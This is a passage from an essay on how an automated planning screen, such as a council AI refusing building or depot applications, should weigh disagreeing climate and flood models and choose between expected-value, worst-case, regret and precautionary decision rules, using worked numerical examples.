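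The hot models also pulled up the average. According to Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations*, the CMIP6 average has warmed around 25% faster than the real world over the past 55 years. RealClimate (2021), a blog by climate scientists, called discussion of that average pointless because the selection of models behind it was somewhat arbitrary and still growing.

For its 2021 report the IPCC therefore stopped using the plain average for global temperature. It averaged the results of three studies that had weighted the CMIP6 models by their agreement with past temperatures, then combined that average with a simple climate model tuned to the best estimate of climate sensitivity. Depending on the scenario, this "assessed warming" was 0.2 to 0.7 degrees lower in 2100 than the plain average. For SSP3-7.0, a high-emissions scenario, *GCMagicc v1* (2026) gives a middle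 projection of 4.3 degrees for the raw ensemble and 3.6 for the IPCC's version. An automated rule that blocked coal mines whenever the middle projection passed four degrees would block them only if it used the raw ensemble.

The IPCC supplied corrected projections only for global temperature and sea level, which is very little of what a screen would need. Anyone who wants the rainfall over one river has to go back to the raw models. Hausfather, Marvel and their co-authors suggested dropping every model that warms by less than 1.4 or more than 2.2 degrees by the time carbon dioxide has doubled. This closely reproduces the IPCC's global figures but discards 40% of the models. A similar filter based on long-run sensitivity discards 60%.

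Models that warm too fast still contain useful information about other things. The severity of drought in the American Southwest, for instance, has little to do with a model's climate sensitivity, so one of these models might still have the best account of it. They are also useful for studying the worst outcomes, which are unlikely but possible. One way to keep using them is to compare what all the models show at two degrees of warming, whenever each one reaches it. That works well for questions about a two-degree world, but it's less helpful for houses that have to last until 2126, because the council also needs to know when that warming will arrive.

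The result also depends on which observations scientists use to test the models. Past surface temperatures count against the hot models, but some of the cool, low-sensitivity models have failed to reproduce how quickly the gap between the energy the Earth absorbs and the energy it emits has grown since 2001, as measured by satellites.

### Equal weights, earned weights or a bare range

Weighting all models equally has been the usual practice, partly because nobody had found a general method that did better. It is simple and hard to manipulate after the fact, but it gives the most influence to whichever research group submits the most versions of its model.

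The main alternative is to weight models by skill and independence together. A common formula gives model *i* a weight proportional to

$$w_i\propto\frac{e^{-(D_i/\sigma_D)^2}}{1+\sum_{j\neq i}e^{-(S_{ij}/\sigma_S)^2}}$$

where $D_i$ is the model's distance from observations and $S_{ij}$ is its distance from model *j*. The top of the fraction shrinks as the fit gets worse. The bottom is close to one for a model unlike any other, and equals three for a model with two exact copies in an otherwise dissimilar ensemble, so that the three share a single vote. Somebody still has to choose the two constants. As Brunner et al. explain, a strict choice for skill leaves only a few models with any influence, and a generous one does almost nothing.

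Suppose the council has five models that project the height of the test flood in 2070, and the ground floors stand at 5.0 metres. Three of the models are versions of one code and project 5.2 metres. The other two are unrelated and project 4.8 and 4.7 metres.

| How the council combines them | Projected water level | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Every model counts equally | 5.02 m | Block |
| Every separate code counts equally | 4.90 m | Allow |
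| The shared code counts double for its good record | 4.98 m | Allow |
| The shared code counts triple for its good record | 5.02 m | Block |
| Report the range only | 4.7 to 5.2 m | None without a further rule |

Whether a good record should count double or triple is not a question the developer's hydrologist could settle by studying the estuary.

Jiang, Shi and Raftery (2026), in *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models*, weight each model in proportion to its probability given observed temperatures. They object that the IPCC relied on expert judgement, which makes its estimate hard to validate. Using 37 CMIP6 models, they estimated somewhat more warming per tonne of carbon dioxide than the IPCC did, with less uncertainty, and their method predicted held-out observations well.

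This answer isn't neutral. The analysis covers only 2016 to 2024, which is short enough that natural swings could give a model a high weight partly by luck. Jiang and colleagues also grouped their models by name, so ACCESS-CM2 and two versions of HadGEM3 count as separate entries even though they share an atmospheric component. In an earlier comparison they cite, Bayesian averaging reduced uncertainty more than other methods but was also the most sensitive to its input assumptions. That combination is worrying in a tool for refusing people, because the narrow range would look reassuring to an official who hadn't seen the assumptions.

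Reporting only a range avoids having to choose how to weight the models. But the most extreme models set the ends of the range, and adding a model can never narrow it. The sea could also rise by more than any model projects.

When an AI screens applications, correcting for models that share code seems the easiest step to defend, because shared code is documented. Weighting models by skill needs more caution. A council could run each application under several reasonable sets of weights and let the AI decide only if they all give the same result.

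### Disagreement about a single address

Models that agree about a region can disagree badly about the particular plots in it where people apply to build. Much of the evidence concerns companies that sell climate-risk scores for individual buildings. Researchers at CarbonPlan, an American climate research nonprofit, asked nine of these companies for scores at 342 post offices and schools. Seven declined or did not reply. The other two, Jupiter Intelligence and XDI, supplied the data for *Climate risk companies don’t always agree* (Chegwidden, Koerth and Freeman, 2024).

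Jupiter projected that wildfire risk would rise by the year 2100 at 30% of the California sites and XDI at 33%, but both projected a rise at only 12%. If each company had picked its sites at random, they would have overlapped at about 10%. They overlapped more on coastal flooding in New York City, where Jupiter projected a rise at 53% of sites, XDI at 23% and both at 21%. Jupiter therefore projected a rise at nearly all the sites where XDI did. Insurance Journal (2024) reported this overlap as "only 21%", but it could not have been higher than 23%. The companies also measure different things, since XDI scores the value at risk and Jupiter scores the physical hazard. Many of the California sites were already in the top category for fire, so their scores could not rise.

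Another 21% figure, more widely repeated, comes from Bloomberg's analysis of properties in Los Angeles County. It compared a flood model from First Street, the company behind the climate-risk scores on the property site Zillow, with one from the University of California, Irvine. Carrier Management (2025), reprinting a Bloomberg article about Zillow's removal of the scores, said that the two models had "matched just 21% of the time". Insurance Journal, which carried Bloomberg's account of the analysis in 2024, described a match as the two models giving a property similar scores.

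The peer-reviewed source for the comparison is Schubert, Mach and Sanders, in *National‐Scale Flood Hazard Data Unfit for Urban Risk Management* (2024), and its figure for the county is 24% or 20%, depending on whether the Irvine model includes street drains. They use a precise measure, the model agreement index. If *A* is the area that one model floods to a depth of more than 30 centimetres, and *B* is the area that the other does, then

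$$\text{MAI}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The formula leaves out land that both models keep dry. If each model predicts flooding at 120 of 1,000 equal-sized houses, and 40 of those houses are the same, the index is 40 out of the 200 flooded by at least one model, or 20%, although the models agree about 840 of the 1,000. "Matched 21% of the time" therefore understates how often the models agree overall. For people who have been refused, though, the disagreement is large, because the other model would have cleared two thirds of the houses that the first one flooded.

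The Los Angeles result was more lopsided. For a flood with a 1% chance in any year, First Street's flooded area was 2.57 times as large as the one in the Irvine model with drains, and the index was 20%. These figures imply that only about 23% of First Street's flooded area also flooded in the Irvine model, while about 60% of Irvine's also flooded in First Street's. A city that switched from one model to the other would refuse a largely different set of people.

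The disagreement mostly disappeared at larger scales. First Street estimated that 495,000 people were in the county's flood zone, and the estimate from the Irvine model without drains was 425,000. But their estimates of the people exposed in each town typically differed fourfold. The results also differed on which groups were more exposed. Black residents were considerably overexposed in the Irvine model but not in First Street's data.

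Schubert and colleagues have good reasons to prefer their own model, which includes detailed local data on levees and more than 150,000 drain inlets. But according to Chegwidden and colleagues, two of them have a stake in a competing flood-risk company. First Street responded in Smart Cities Dive that the study had compared one model with another and had used a version of First Street's model that was several years old. Sanders acknowledged there that Los Angeles had not had a flood extreme enough to test either model. The study is strong evidence that at least one model is badly wrong about individual properties, but weaker evidence about which one.

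Other comparisons support this. In *A Risk Professional's Guide to Physical Risk Assessments* (2025), the Global Association of Risk Professionals gave 13 companies the same 100 properties, and the correlation between pairs of companies' flood damage estimates ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. These are correlations of outputs, so they can't be used in the formula for effective models. In *Why Vendors Disagree* (2026), Steinberg asked six companies about eleven points on a motorway near Paris. All six projected flooding at one point beside the Seine, but across all eleven points their agreement was no better than chance. The test was harsh, since it counted a millimetre of water as a flood. More troublingly, none of the seven companies in Steinberg's wider study measured how closely the climate models behind its own scores agreed.

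Some of these disagreements have nothing to do with the future climate. One company in GARP's study reported no days above 35 degrees at a property in Hong Kong where another reported 192, because the first used zero to mean that heat was no threat to the building. GARP left a minus sign off one longitude, which put a Scottish property in the North Sea, and only some of the companies noticed. The flood estimates were for 2030, and the Los Angeles study used present-day rainfall, so models can disagree about an address even without projecting far ahead. The council could reduce this kind of disagreement now by checking coordinates, surveying floor heights and mapping drains.

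A model can be accurate overall and still misjudge the risk to individual houses. Dusseau et al. (2026) found that three commercial models came within 4% of the past loss rates of America's national flood insurance programme. An insurer with thousands of policies can tolerate a model that puts too much risk on one house and too little on the next, because the errors largely cancel across its policies, but the family in the first house still has its risk overstated.

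### One probability, several, or a range that depends on the stakes

The models will still disagree after the council corrects the coordinates and discounts the copies. The council could average them into a single probability, which always gives the screen a number to compare with its threshold. Averages have also performed fairly well. The combined COVID-19 forecast was among the few whose ranges contained the actual outcome about as often as they should have, and before CMIP6 the average of all climate models had outperformed any individual model.

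It is unclear what the weights in a weighted average of models mean. They can't be the probability that each model is right, since modellers already know that none is exactly right. An average also hides how far apart the models were. Two equally weighted models that each give a 0.5% yearly chance of flooding have the same average as one that gives zero and one that gives 1%. The developer has a much better case for a second opinion when the models disagree, but couldn't tell from the average that they did.

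A second option is to keep a set of probabilities, one for each model or weighting that experts consider reasonable. The screen blocks the action if every probability is above the threshold and allows it if every one is below. If some are above and some below, the evidence hasn't settled the question and the screen needs another rule. This represents the disagreement more honestly than an average does, but a single eccentric model can widen the set so much that almost no cases are settled. Removing that model requires deciding how much support a model needs, and the set doesn't record degrees of support.

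The decision theorist Brian Hill replaces the single set of probabilities with a series of sets, each containing the one before. He developed this approach in *Confidence and Decision* (2013) and later work. The narrowest set represents a precise claim that experts hold with little confidence, and the widest represents a vague claim that they hold with high confidence. The stakes of a decision determine how much confidence it requires, and the decision maker uses the narrowest set that meets the requirement.

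Suppose the best-supported models put the yearly chance of water reaching the ground floors at the estuary in 2070 at 0.7% to 0.9%. Adding less well-supported models widens the range to 0.4% to 1.5%, and adding every proposed model widens it to 0.1% to 3%. The threshold is 0.5%. For a garden office, where little is at stake either way, the council could use the first range and refuse automatically. Forty houses matter much more, both to the people who want them and to those who might be flooded in them, so the council would have to use at least the second range. That range straddles the threshold, so it would not justify automatically refusing the houses, even though the models and threshold are the same.

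Richard Bradley, Casey Helgeson and Hill applied this approach to the IPCC in *Climate Change Assessments: Confidence, Probability, and Decision* (2017). The IPCC often labels a finding with both a likelihood, such as "very likely", and a level of confidence, such as "medium", without explaining how a decision maker should use both. In their account, the likelihood describes a set of probabilities, and the confidence label shows how high the stakes can be before a decision maker needs a wider set.

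In *Making Confident Decisions with Model Ensembles* (2021), Joe Roussos, Bradley and Roman Frigg examined hurricane insurance. Insurers set premiums partly from models of how often hurricanes will hit the coast, and the models differ on questions such as the effect of warmer seas. The usual practice is to average them. They propose that an insurer instead start with the estimates it trusts most and include more as the stakes rise. A company that could be ruined by an error would then set its prices using a wider range of estimates than one risking a small loss.

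The confidence approach suits an automated screen better than the other two, mainly because it gives a principled reason for the screen to handle some cases and pass others on. But somebody has to rank the models and decide how much confidence each level of stakes requires, and there is no formula for either. A developer might also split forty houses into forty applications, each with low stakes, so the council would have to assess the stakes of the whole scheme. The approach also doesn't settle what to do when the range straddles the threshold. The answer depends on whether the decision rule weighs expected losses or guards against the worst case.

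### Whose values are in the weights?

Critics of model weighting argue that it hides a value judgement inside what looks like a technical step. The argument goes back to the philosopher Richard Rudner, who wrote in 1953 that scientists make value judgements whenever they accept a hypothesis, because the amount of evidence they should demand depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept hypotheses at all, because they can report probabilities and leave the value judgements to whoever makes the decision.

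Justin Biddle and Eric Winsberg argued in 2010 that Jeffrey's reply fails for climate models. The probabilities depend on which models exist and what they are good at, which depends on what earlier modellers thought most important to get right, for instance global temperature ahead of rainfall. Decades of such choices have built up in the code, and nobody could now list them, let alone work out what the probabilities would have been with different priorities.

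The estuary council could weight its flood models by how well they reproduce ordinary high tides or by how well they reproduce the few worst surges on record, and the two methods might well rank the models differently. It could also penalise a model more heavily for missing a flood than for a false alarm. That would favour the people who might live there in 2070 over the developer, though it would appear in the documents as a scoring formula. Deriving the weights from data, as Jiang and colleagues do, makes the calculation reproducible, but somebody still has to choose which data to use and which errors to count.

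Wendy Parker's 2014 reply is the most convincing. She argued that many modelling choices come from practical limits, such as computing power or the code a group already has, so it is misleading to call them all values. She added that scientists can give coarser estimates. If one set of priorities would produce a 0.6% estimate of the chance of flooding and another 0.9%, they can report "between 0.5% and 1%", and the choice of priorities no longer affects the answer. The philosopher Gregor Betz argued similarly in 2013 that scientists should hedge their claims until they are beyond reasonable doubt.

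This reply works well for a scientific report but less well for a screen, because the coarse range will sometimes include the threshold, and anyone who narrows the range to reach a verdict has to make the value judgement that the range avoided. The council can at least choose its weights before it sees which applications they would block, and publish the verdicts that the other weights it considered would have produced.

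## Should the rule weigh expected costs or guard against the worst case?

When credible models fall on both sides of the threshold, the verdict depends on the decision rule. Suppose the council receives another invented application at the same estuary, this time for a chemical depot. Allowing the depot would bring gains of £10 million, but a flood that breached the tanks would cause a loss of £200 million, both at today's value. Refusing would leave the land as it is, which counts as £0. Of the council's ten models, seven put the chance of a breach during the depot's lifetime at 1%, two at 6% and one at 40%.

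If the chance is $p$, allowing the depot is worth $10-200p$. That equals zero, the value of refusing, when

$$p=\frac{10}{200}=5\%$$

A council that knew the chance of a flood and cared only about the expected total would block the depot if that chance were above 5%. This threshold depends only on the stakes, not on flood science, and would be 10% if the depot were worth 20. On the figures given, the expected value of allowing the depot is 8 if the 1% models are right, −2 if the 6% models are right and −70 if the 40% model is right.

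### Averaging the models

An *expected-value rule* weighs each outcome's benefit or cost by its probability and picks the option with the best total. It needs a single probability, which here means an average of the ten models. With equal weights, the average is

$$\frac{7\times1\%+2\times6\%+40\%}{10}=5.9\%$$

Allowing the depot is then worth −1.8, so the rule blocks it. If the council halves the weight of the 40% model, perhaps because it reproduces past surges badly, the average drops to 4.1%. Allowing the depot is then worth +1.8, so it goes ahead.

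Both sides could exploit an equal-weight average. The firm could bring it below 5% by submitting three more copies of a 1% model. An objector who had supplied the tenth model could get a refusal with any figure above 31%.

The usual defence of expected value is that it gives the best total over many decisions. A car insurer can absorb a large loss on one driver because it gains a little on thousands of others. But this works only if the losses are mostly independent, and a model error can affect many decisions at once. If the 40% model is right about this depot, it's probably right about every other depot the council has allowed on the estuary, and the losses will arrive together. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reports a similar criticism by the economist Alan Randall, who thinks methods that depend on the law of large numbers are poorly suited to one-off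 catastrophes. It also reports the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's objection that adding up gains and losses ignores who receives them and whether those people agreed to the risk. At the depot, the firm would get most of the gain of 10, while its neighbours would bear most of the loss of 200.

An expected-value rule can still be cautious. If the council thinks a large loss is worse than its money value suggests, and counts the 200 as 250, the threshold drops to 4%. The depot then fails the test even with the lower average of 4.1%. Some writers think no further precaution is needed when the probabilities are known, but they aren't known here, because the ten models disagree fortyfold. Hansson calls treating the world as though it had the fixed odds of a casino the "tuxedo fallacy", and relying on a figure as precise as 5.9% seems to make that mistake.

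### Guarding against the worst model

The *maximin* rule picks the option whose worst result is least bad. In its textbook form, each result is a possible outcome. The worst outcome of allowing the depot is a net loss of 190, and refusing gives 0, so maximin blocks the depot even if all ten models put the chance of a breach at one in a billion. A council that applied this form consistently would struggle to approve even minor projects, because almost any project has some possible outcome that is worse than refusing it.

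A milder form, the *worst-model rule*, scores each option by its expected value under the model least favourable to it. Allowing the depot scores −70 under the 40% model and refusing scores 0, so this rule also blocks the depot. Unlike textbook maximin, it would allow the depot if every model put the chance below 5%.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* gives two separate grounds for such pessimism. One is *ambiguity aversion*, the view that people who can't assign sharp probabilities should decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. The other is *risk avoidance*, which means giving extra weight to bad outcomes even when their probabilities are sharp. A refused firm has reason to ask which of these the council relied on, because better models could remove the grounds for a refusal based on ambiguity but might do nothing about one based on risk avoidance.

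*Minimax regret* measures how much worse each option is than the best option under each model. If the council allows the depot and the 40% model is right, it is 70 worse off than if it had refused. If it refuses and the 1% models are right, it is 8 worse off than if it had allowed the depot. The rule picks the option with the smaller maximum regret, which here is refusing the depot.

A compromise named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz mixes the worst and best results, with a weight $\alpha$ on pessimism. For the depot, this gives

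$$\alpha(-70)+(1-\alpha)(8)=8-78\alpha$$

which turns negative once $\alpha$ passes about 0.10. Even a council that put nine tenths of the weight on the best result would only just allow the depot.

The rules separate if the council discards the 40% model.

| Rule | All ten models | Without the 40% model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, equal weights | Block (−1.8 against 0) | Allow (+5.8 against 0) |
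| Worst model | Block (−70 against 0) | Block (−2 against 0) |
| Minimax regret | Block (regret of 70 against 8) | Allow (regret of 2 against 8) |
| Hurwicz | Block if the weight on pessimism exceeds about 0.10 | Block if it exceeds 0.80 |

With nine models left, a council following the worst-model rule gives up a likely gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 2. Under minimax regret it doesn't, because that rule also counts what the council loses by refusing. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret as a rule of precaution for this reason. Hansson disagrees because he takes precaution to mean avoiding the worst outcome. He illustrates the difference with a dying lake. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, might be unnecessary or might fail, and in every case it would do some harm to animals that drink the water. Minimax regret recommends adding it, because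 the greatest regret would come from withholding a treatment that could have saved the lake. Maximin recommends doing nothing, because the worst outcome is a dead lake with contaminated water.

Under minimax regret, a new proposal can change the decision on an existing one even if the new proposal is itself rejected, which would be hard to explain to an applicant. Suppose the council has discarded the 40% model and is about to allow the depot. Someone then proposes a sea wall for the same site, worth 8 if the chance is 6% and −1 if it is 1%. The greatest regret from allowing the depot rises from 2 to 10, because the wall would have been much better under the 6% models. The greatest regret is 9 for the wall and still 8 for refusing everything, so the council refuses both the depot and the wall.

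The worst-model, regret and Hurwicz rules all ignore how many models agree, so a hundred versions of one code count the same as one. This avoids the copying problem, but it can also let a single outlying model change the decision. With the 1% models still in the set, one model above 9% is enough to block the depot under minimax regret, and one above 5% is enough under the worst-model rule. An objector with a modest budget could probably commission such a model.

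### What a pause is worth

All these verdicts assume that the council has to decide now and for good. Suppose instead that it can hold the application for a year while a study that costs 1 finds out which model is right. Treat each model's weight as its chance of being right, which is a simplification because every model is at least slightly wrong. There is then a 70% chance that the study supports the 1% models, in which case the council allows the depot and gains 8. Otherwise it refuses and gets 0. The pause is worth

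$$0.7\times8-1=4.6$$

Pausing for the study is better than allowing the depot at once (−1.8) or refusing it for good (0). If the council halves the weight of the 40% model, the pause is still the best option, worth 4.9 against 1.8 for allowing the depot at once. That model's weight changed the verdict when the council had to choose immediately, but it no longer affects what the council should do today. With equal weights, the study is worth doing if it has more than about an 18% chance of identifying the right model.

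Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) gave the classic argument for this kind of patience. When one option is irreversible and better information is coming, keeping the other option open has a value of its own, which economists call *quasi-option value*, even for someone who is indifferent to risk. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* gives the example of a forest that could be cleared for farming. If the forest turns out to contain valuable genetic material, keeping it is worth 320, against 140 for clearing it later. If not, keeping it is worth only 60. An owner who waits can take the better option in either case, but one who clears the forest now can't bring it back.

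A refused firm can usually apply again, but a depot is hard to remove once it is running. Quasi-option value therefore tends to favour holding an application over granting it. It also favours holding an application over refusing it for good.

It isn't clear how much quasi-option value, the value of being able to learn more before committing, matters in practice. The OECD describes a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests in which it justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey about water quality at an Iowa lake, by contrast, it came to over 75% of what people would pay for the improvement, though the sample was only 158 people.

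Waiting is not worthwhile if the council learns nothing from it, because the council spends 1 and faces the same choice a year later. High and low projections of sea level stay close together for decades, so the council would learn little about sea level in 2070 from five more years of tide readings. It might learn a lot from a survey of ground heights within a month. Before delaying an application, the council should be able to name a measurement that could change its decision.

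Waiting also fails when the information comes only from going ahead. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. If the only way to learn how a new kind of tank behaves in a flood is to build one, a blanket block prevents anyone from finding out, and a small trial may be better than a pause.

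Finally, delay can do lasting harm. If the firm's lenders withdraw whenever the council holds an application, a pause has the same effect as a refusal and costs an extra 1. The OECD notes that climate policy risks irreversible losses on both sides, because money spent on cutting emissions may be unrecoverable and the warming that builds up while governments wait may be permanent. If an automated screen held up a sea wall to wait for better data, the area could flood before the wall was built. A pause is also a block, because the council is withholding something that somebody wants, and without an end date it can become a refusal that nobody has to justify.

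### Changing the project

The firm could also change the depot, an option left out of a choice between allowing and refusing it. Suppose the firm could spend 3 to raise its tanks and build a second wall around them, and that this would cut the loss in a breach from 200 to 20.

| Option | 1% models | 6% models | 40% model | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow as proposed | 8 | −2 | −70 | −1.8 |
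| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Allow with raised tanks | 6.8 | 5.8 | −1 | 5.8 |

Raising the tanks has the best average and the smallest maximum regret, 1.2. Under the worst-model rule, the AI would still refuse the depot, because one model alone projects a loss of 1. Pausing also loses its advantage. If raised tanks remain an option afterwards, waiting for the study is worth 5.76, slightly less than the 5.82 from allowing the safer depot now.

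*Robust decision-making*, which Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND for deep uncertainty, is a way of searching for options like this. Analysts start with a proposed plan, without trying to agree on probabilities first. They run the models under a very large number of different combinations of assumptions and look for the ones in which the plan fails. They then change the plan to deal with those failures and run the models again. At the depot, they might find that nearly all the serious losses occur when the sea overtops one stretch of wall, which would lead them to the tanks.

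The aim is to find an option that does tolerably well under most of the models, even if it isn't the best under any of them. One test is whether, under a given model, any other option beats it by more than a set amount. If the council sets that amount at 2, the depot with raised tanks passes under all ten models, the depot as proposed passes under seven, and refusing passes under one.

Someone still has to choose the 2 and the range of assumptions to run. The method usually shows trade-offs without producing a strict ranking, which is more useful to a planning officer than to software that has to return a verdict. It also adds little when there are only two options. Its main lesson for automated refusals is that the range of available options matters. A screen that can only accept or decline will never find the raised tanks, however good its models are. PlanAssist, the English planning tool,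 can at least recommend acceptance with conditions.

### Rio, Wingspread and the paralysis objection

A *precautionary rule* allows a decision-maker to restrict an action because of a serious possible harm before anyone has shown that the harm is probable. Such rules are usually justified by the precautionary principle, which has several versions. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. On this version, the depot's owners can't insist that the council wait until all ten models agree. But it doesn't require the council to refuse the depot, and because it covers only "cost-effective" measures, the council can still use all the calculations above.

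About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists agreed on a stronger version in 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. They agreed that when an activity threatens health or the environment, precautionary measures *should* be taken even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and that the activity's proponent bears the burden of proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the proponent has to show safety to some agreed standard, not prove absolute safety. One argument for placing the burden there is that it gives firms a reason to study their own risks, which they might prefer not to know about if opponents had to prove the danger.

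The Wingspread statement also requires the decision process to be open and democratic, include the people it might affect, and examine the full range of alternatives. These requirements get less attention. Nobody could honestly use this version of the principle to justify a screen that rejects forty houses within the hour and gives a one-line reason.

The best-known objection comes from *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003), which argues that the strong form of the principle "leads in no direction at all". The strong form requires regulating an activity even when nobody can show that it is likely to cause significant harm. But every option carries some risk, including regulation and inaction. Suppose the depot would store chlorine for treating drinking water, and refusing it would slightly raise the chance of a disease outbreak. The principle would then forbid both approving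 the depot and refusing it.

If that is right, it is puzzling that so many people find the principle useful. Sunstein argues that they look at only some of the risks, through what he calls a narrow "viewscreen". They fear losses more than they value equal gains, ignore how unlikely a vivid danger is, and overlook the side effects of regulation. An automated screen may be limited in the same way by design. If its only model is a flood model, it can't account for the outbreak, or for what happens to the families who don't get the forty houses.

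Sunstein does not object to spending money to prevent a small chance of disaster. He regards weak versions of the precautionary principle, such as the Rio Declaration's, as sensible but trivial, since no reasonable person demands certainty. He seems to dismiss them too quickly, because regulators have often cited a lack of proof as a reason to wait, for instance about asbestos and lung disease. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel uses the term "dilemma objection" for the whole argument that weak versions of the principle are empty and strong ones contradict themselves.

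According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steel also found that delays in responding to real hazards have often caused serious and lasting harm, whereas many supposed examples of excessive precaution, such as a warning label on products containing saccharin, involved little or no regulation. This historical comparison supports precaution, though perhaps less strongly than it appears to, because the record contains little evidence of useful products that regulators stopped early.

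### When worst-case reasoning is reasonable

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied to critics of precaution in 2006 by limiting maximin to cases that meet four conditions, adapted from John Rawls. The conditions are that nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes, that the decision makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, that the options maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes, and that those outcomes are realistic.

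The depot probably fails this test. The spread from 1% to 40% arguably meets the condition about probabilities. But people do care about the gain of 10, which is the reason for the application. They might care much less if the firm had another site on higher ground that was almost as good, so a council relying on Gardiner's rule should ask about other sites first. It is also doubtful that a loss of 200 is unacceptable, since a council using the 5% threshold would accept a 1% chance of it. A spill that made the town permanently uninhabitable would more plausibly count as unacceptable.

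Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy, because most other rules also recommend precaution when it sacrifices almost nothing and the alternative may be a catastrophe. For example, if the depot were worth only 0.5, the threshold would be 0.25%, every model's estimate would exceed it, and all four rules in the earlier table would require refusal. Gardiner's conditions identify cases in which maximin is safe to use, but they don't show what to do in harder cases where the rules disagree. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further and denies that Gardiner's rule captures people's intuitions about precaution. It argues that a handful of distinct practices from navigation reflect those intuitions better.

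Steel answers the charge of paralysis with *proportionality*, which has two parts. *Consistency* requires that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution not also rule it out. *Efficiency* means preferring the less costly of the precautions that pass this test. A "version" is a complete rule that specifies a kind of harm, a standard of evidence and a remedy, all of which decision makers can adjust to the case.

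In the chlorine depot example, the rule "take no action that could possibly damage public health" would forbid both approving the depot and refusing it, so it fails the test of consistency. The council could instead require good evidence of harm. If there is good evidence that a flood could breach the tanks, but only speculation that the water company couldn't get chlorine elsewhere, the rule would then count against the depot but not against refusing it. To meet the next test, efficiency, the council should require raised tanks rather than refuse the depot if the tanks would give enough protection and cost everyone less than losing the depot would.

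This is the most useful of the replies to Sunstein, because it lets a refused firm ask what harms refusing might cause, judged by the same standard of evidence, and what cheaper measures the council considered. It can't resolve every case. If the evidence that refusing would cause an outbreak were as good as the evidence about the tanks, a stricter standard would rule out both concerns or neither, and the council would again have to compare the size of the two harms.

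In a review of Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Manson objects that Steel does not define terms such as "catastrophe" and so offers no way to compare a health catastrophe with an economic one. Manson also objects that Steel wants precaution to influence the science, the choice of rule and the rule itself, so the same harm could be counted two or three times.

Double counting of caution is a danger for automated blocks because different organisations control different steps in the process. Suppose the best estimate of the chance of a breach is 1.5%. A public agency chooses a cautious percentile for sea level, which doubles the figure to 3%. The modellers penalise missed floods more than false alarms, which doubles it again to 6%. The depot now fails a 5% threshold, although each organisation has been only moderately careful and the council thinks it is applying a neutral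 rule. If the council also used the most pessimistic model, it would add caution a third time. It would be better to use best estimates up to the last step and add the caution there, where the firm can see it and argue about its size.

### When a tiny chance outweighs everything

The loss from the depot is capped at 200, but some harms have no obvious ceiling, and for those even an expected-value rule can behave like maximin. Suppose there is a 1% chance of losing 200, a 0.1% chance of losing 2,000, a 0.01% chance of losing 20,000, and so on, with each loss ten times larger and ten times less likely. Each step adds 2 to the expected loss, so five steps cancel the depot's gain of 10, and further steps keep raising the total. If each step were instead a hundred times less likely, the total would never exceed about 2.2 and the depot would go ahead. The decision therefore depends on how fast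 the probabilities shrink as the losses grow, in a range where there is no data.

A probability distribution has a *fat tail* if the chance of extreme results shrinks more slowly than exponentially. The economist Martin Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that structural uncertainty tends to produce fat tails, because experience says little about events far outside its range. The argument leads to what Weitzman called the dismal theorem. Write future consumption as $C=e^{g}$, where $g$ is uncertain growth. In a standard formula, an extra pound in the future is worth $C^{-\eta}$, where $\eta$ measures aversion to risk. Its expected worth is

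$$E\left[C^{-\eta}\right]=E\left[e^{-\eta g}\right]$$

If $g$ follows a bell curve with a known spread, the expected worth is finite. If people have to estimate the spread from limited data, they have to average over all possible spreads, which gives a curve with fatter tails. The expected worth then becomes infinite, because the futures in which almost nothing is left dominate the average. Taken literally, this means society should give up practically everything today to have slightly more in those futures.

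Weitzman's paper avoids an infinite expected loss by limiting how bad a catastrophe can be, using a figure like the value economists place on saving a life, but applied to civilisation. The results depend heavily on that figure, and nobody knows how to set it. Weitzman concluded that ordinary cost-benefit studies of climate change deserve scepticism until they properly account for unlikely but extreme outcomes.

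Weitzman's illustrative numbers are now mainly of historical interest. From 22 studies cited by the IPCC in 2007, he estimated a 5% chance that climate sensitivity exceeds seven degrees. After allowing for greenhouse gases released by thawing soils, he roughly guessed that there was a 5% chance of more than ten degrees of warming within about two centuries. The 2020 review led by Sherwood put the chance that climate sensitivity exceeds even five degrees at no more than about 5%, which shows that evidence can considerably reduce the estimated probability of extreme outcomes, even if it can't rule them out.

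Nordhaus (2010) replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the structure of the uncertainty and on people's aversion to risk. The formula makes an extra pound infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero, so a person who followed it would pay almost anything to remove a tiny chance of ruin. In practice, people accept small risks of death for minor benefits, such as when they cross a busy road to buy a newspaper. Weitzman (2011) later said he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular formal version. Even so, when losses have no clear ceiling, the answer can depend more on the assumed tail than on anything the models can estimate well.

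The same arithmetic could lead an automated rule to block everything. The threshold for the depot is 10 divided by the possible loss. If somebody alleges a possible loss of a billion, in the same units, the threshold falls to one in 100 million, and no flood model can rule out a chance that small. One version of the principle, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to the philosopher Martin Peterson, excludes any option with a non-zero probability of an outcome worse than some set level. It would exclude the depot, and probably refusing the depot too, because nobody can show that the chance of a refusal leading to disaster is exactly zero.

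A council could cap the losses it counts. This stops the total from growing without limit, but it treats the destruction of a town and of a country as equally bad if both exceed the cap. The council could also count the remote disasters that might follow from blocking an action. That is fairer, but it may only leave the council comparing two numbers it cannot measure.

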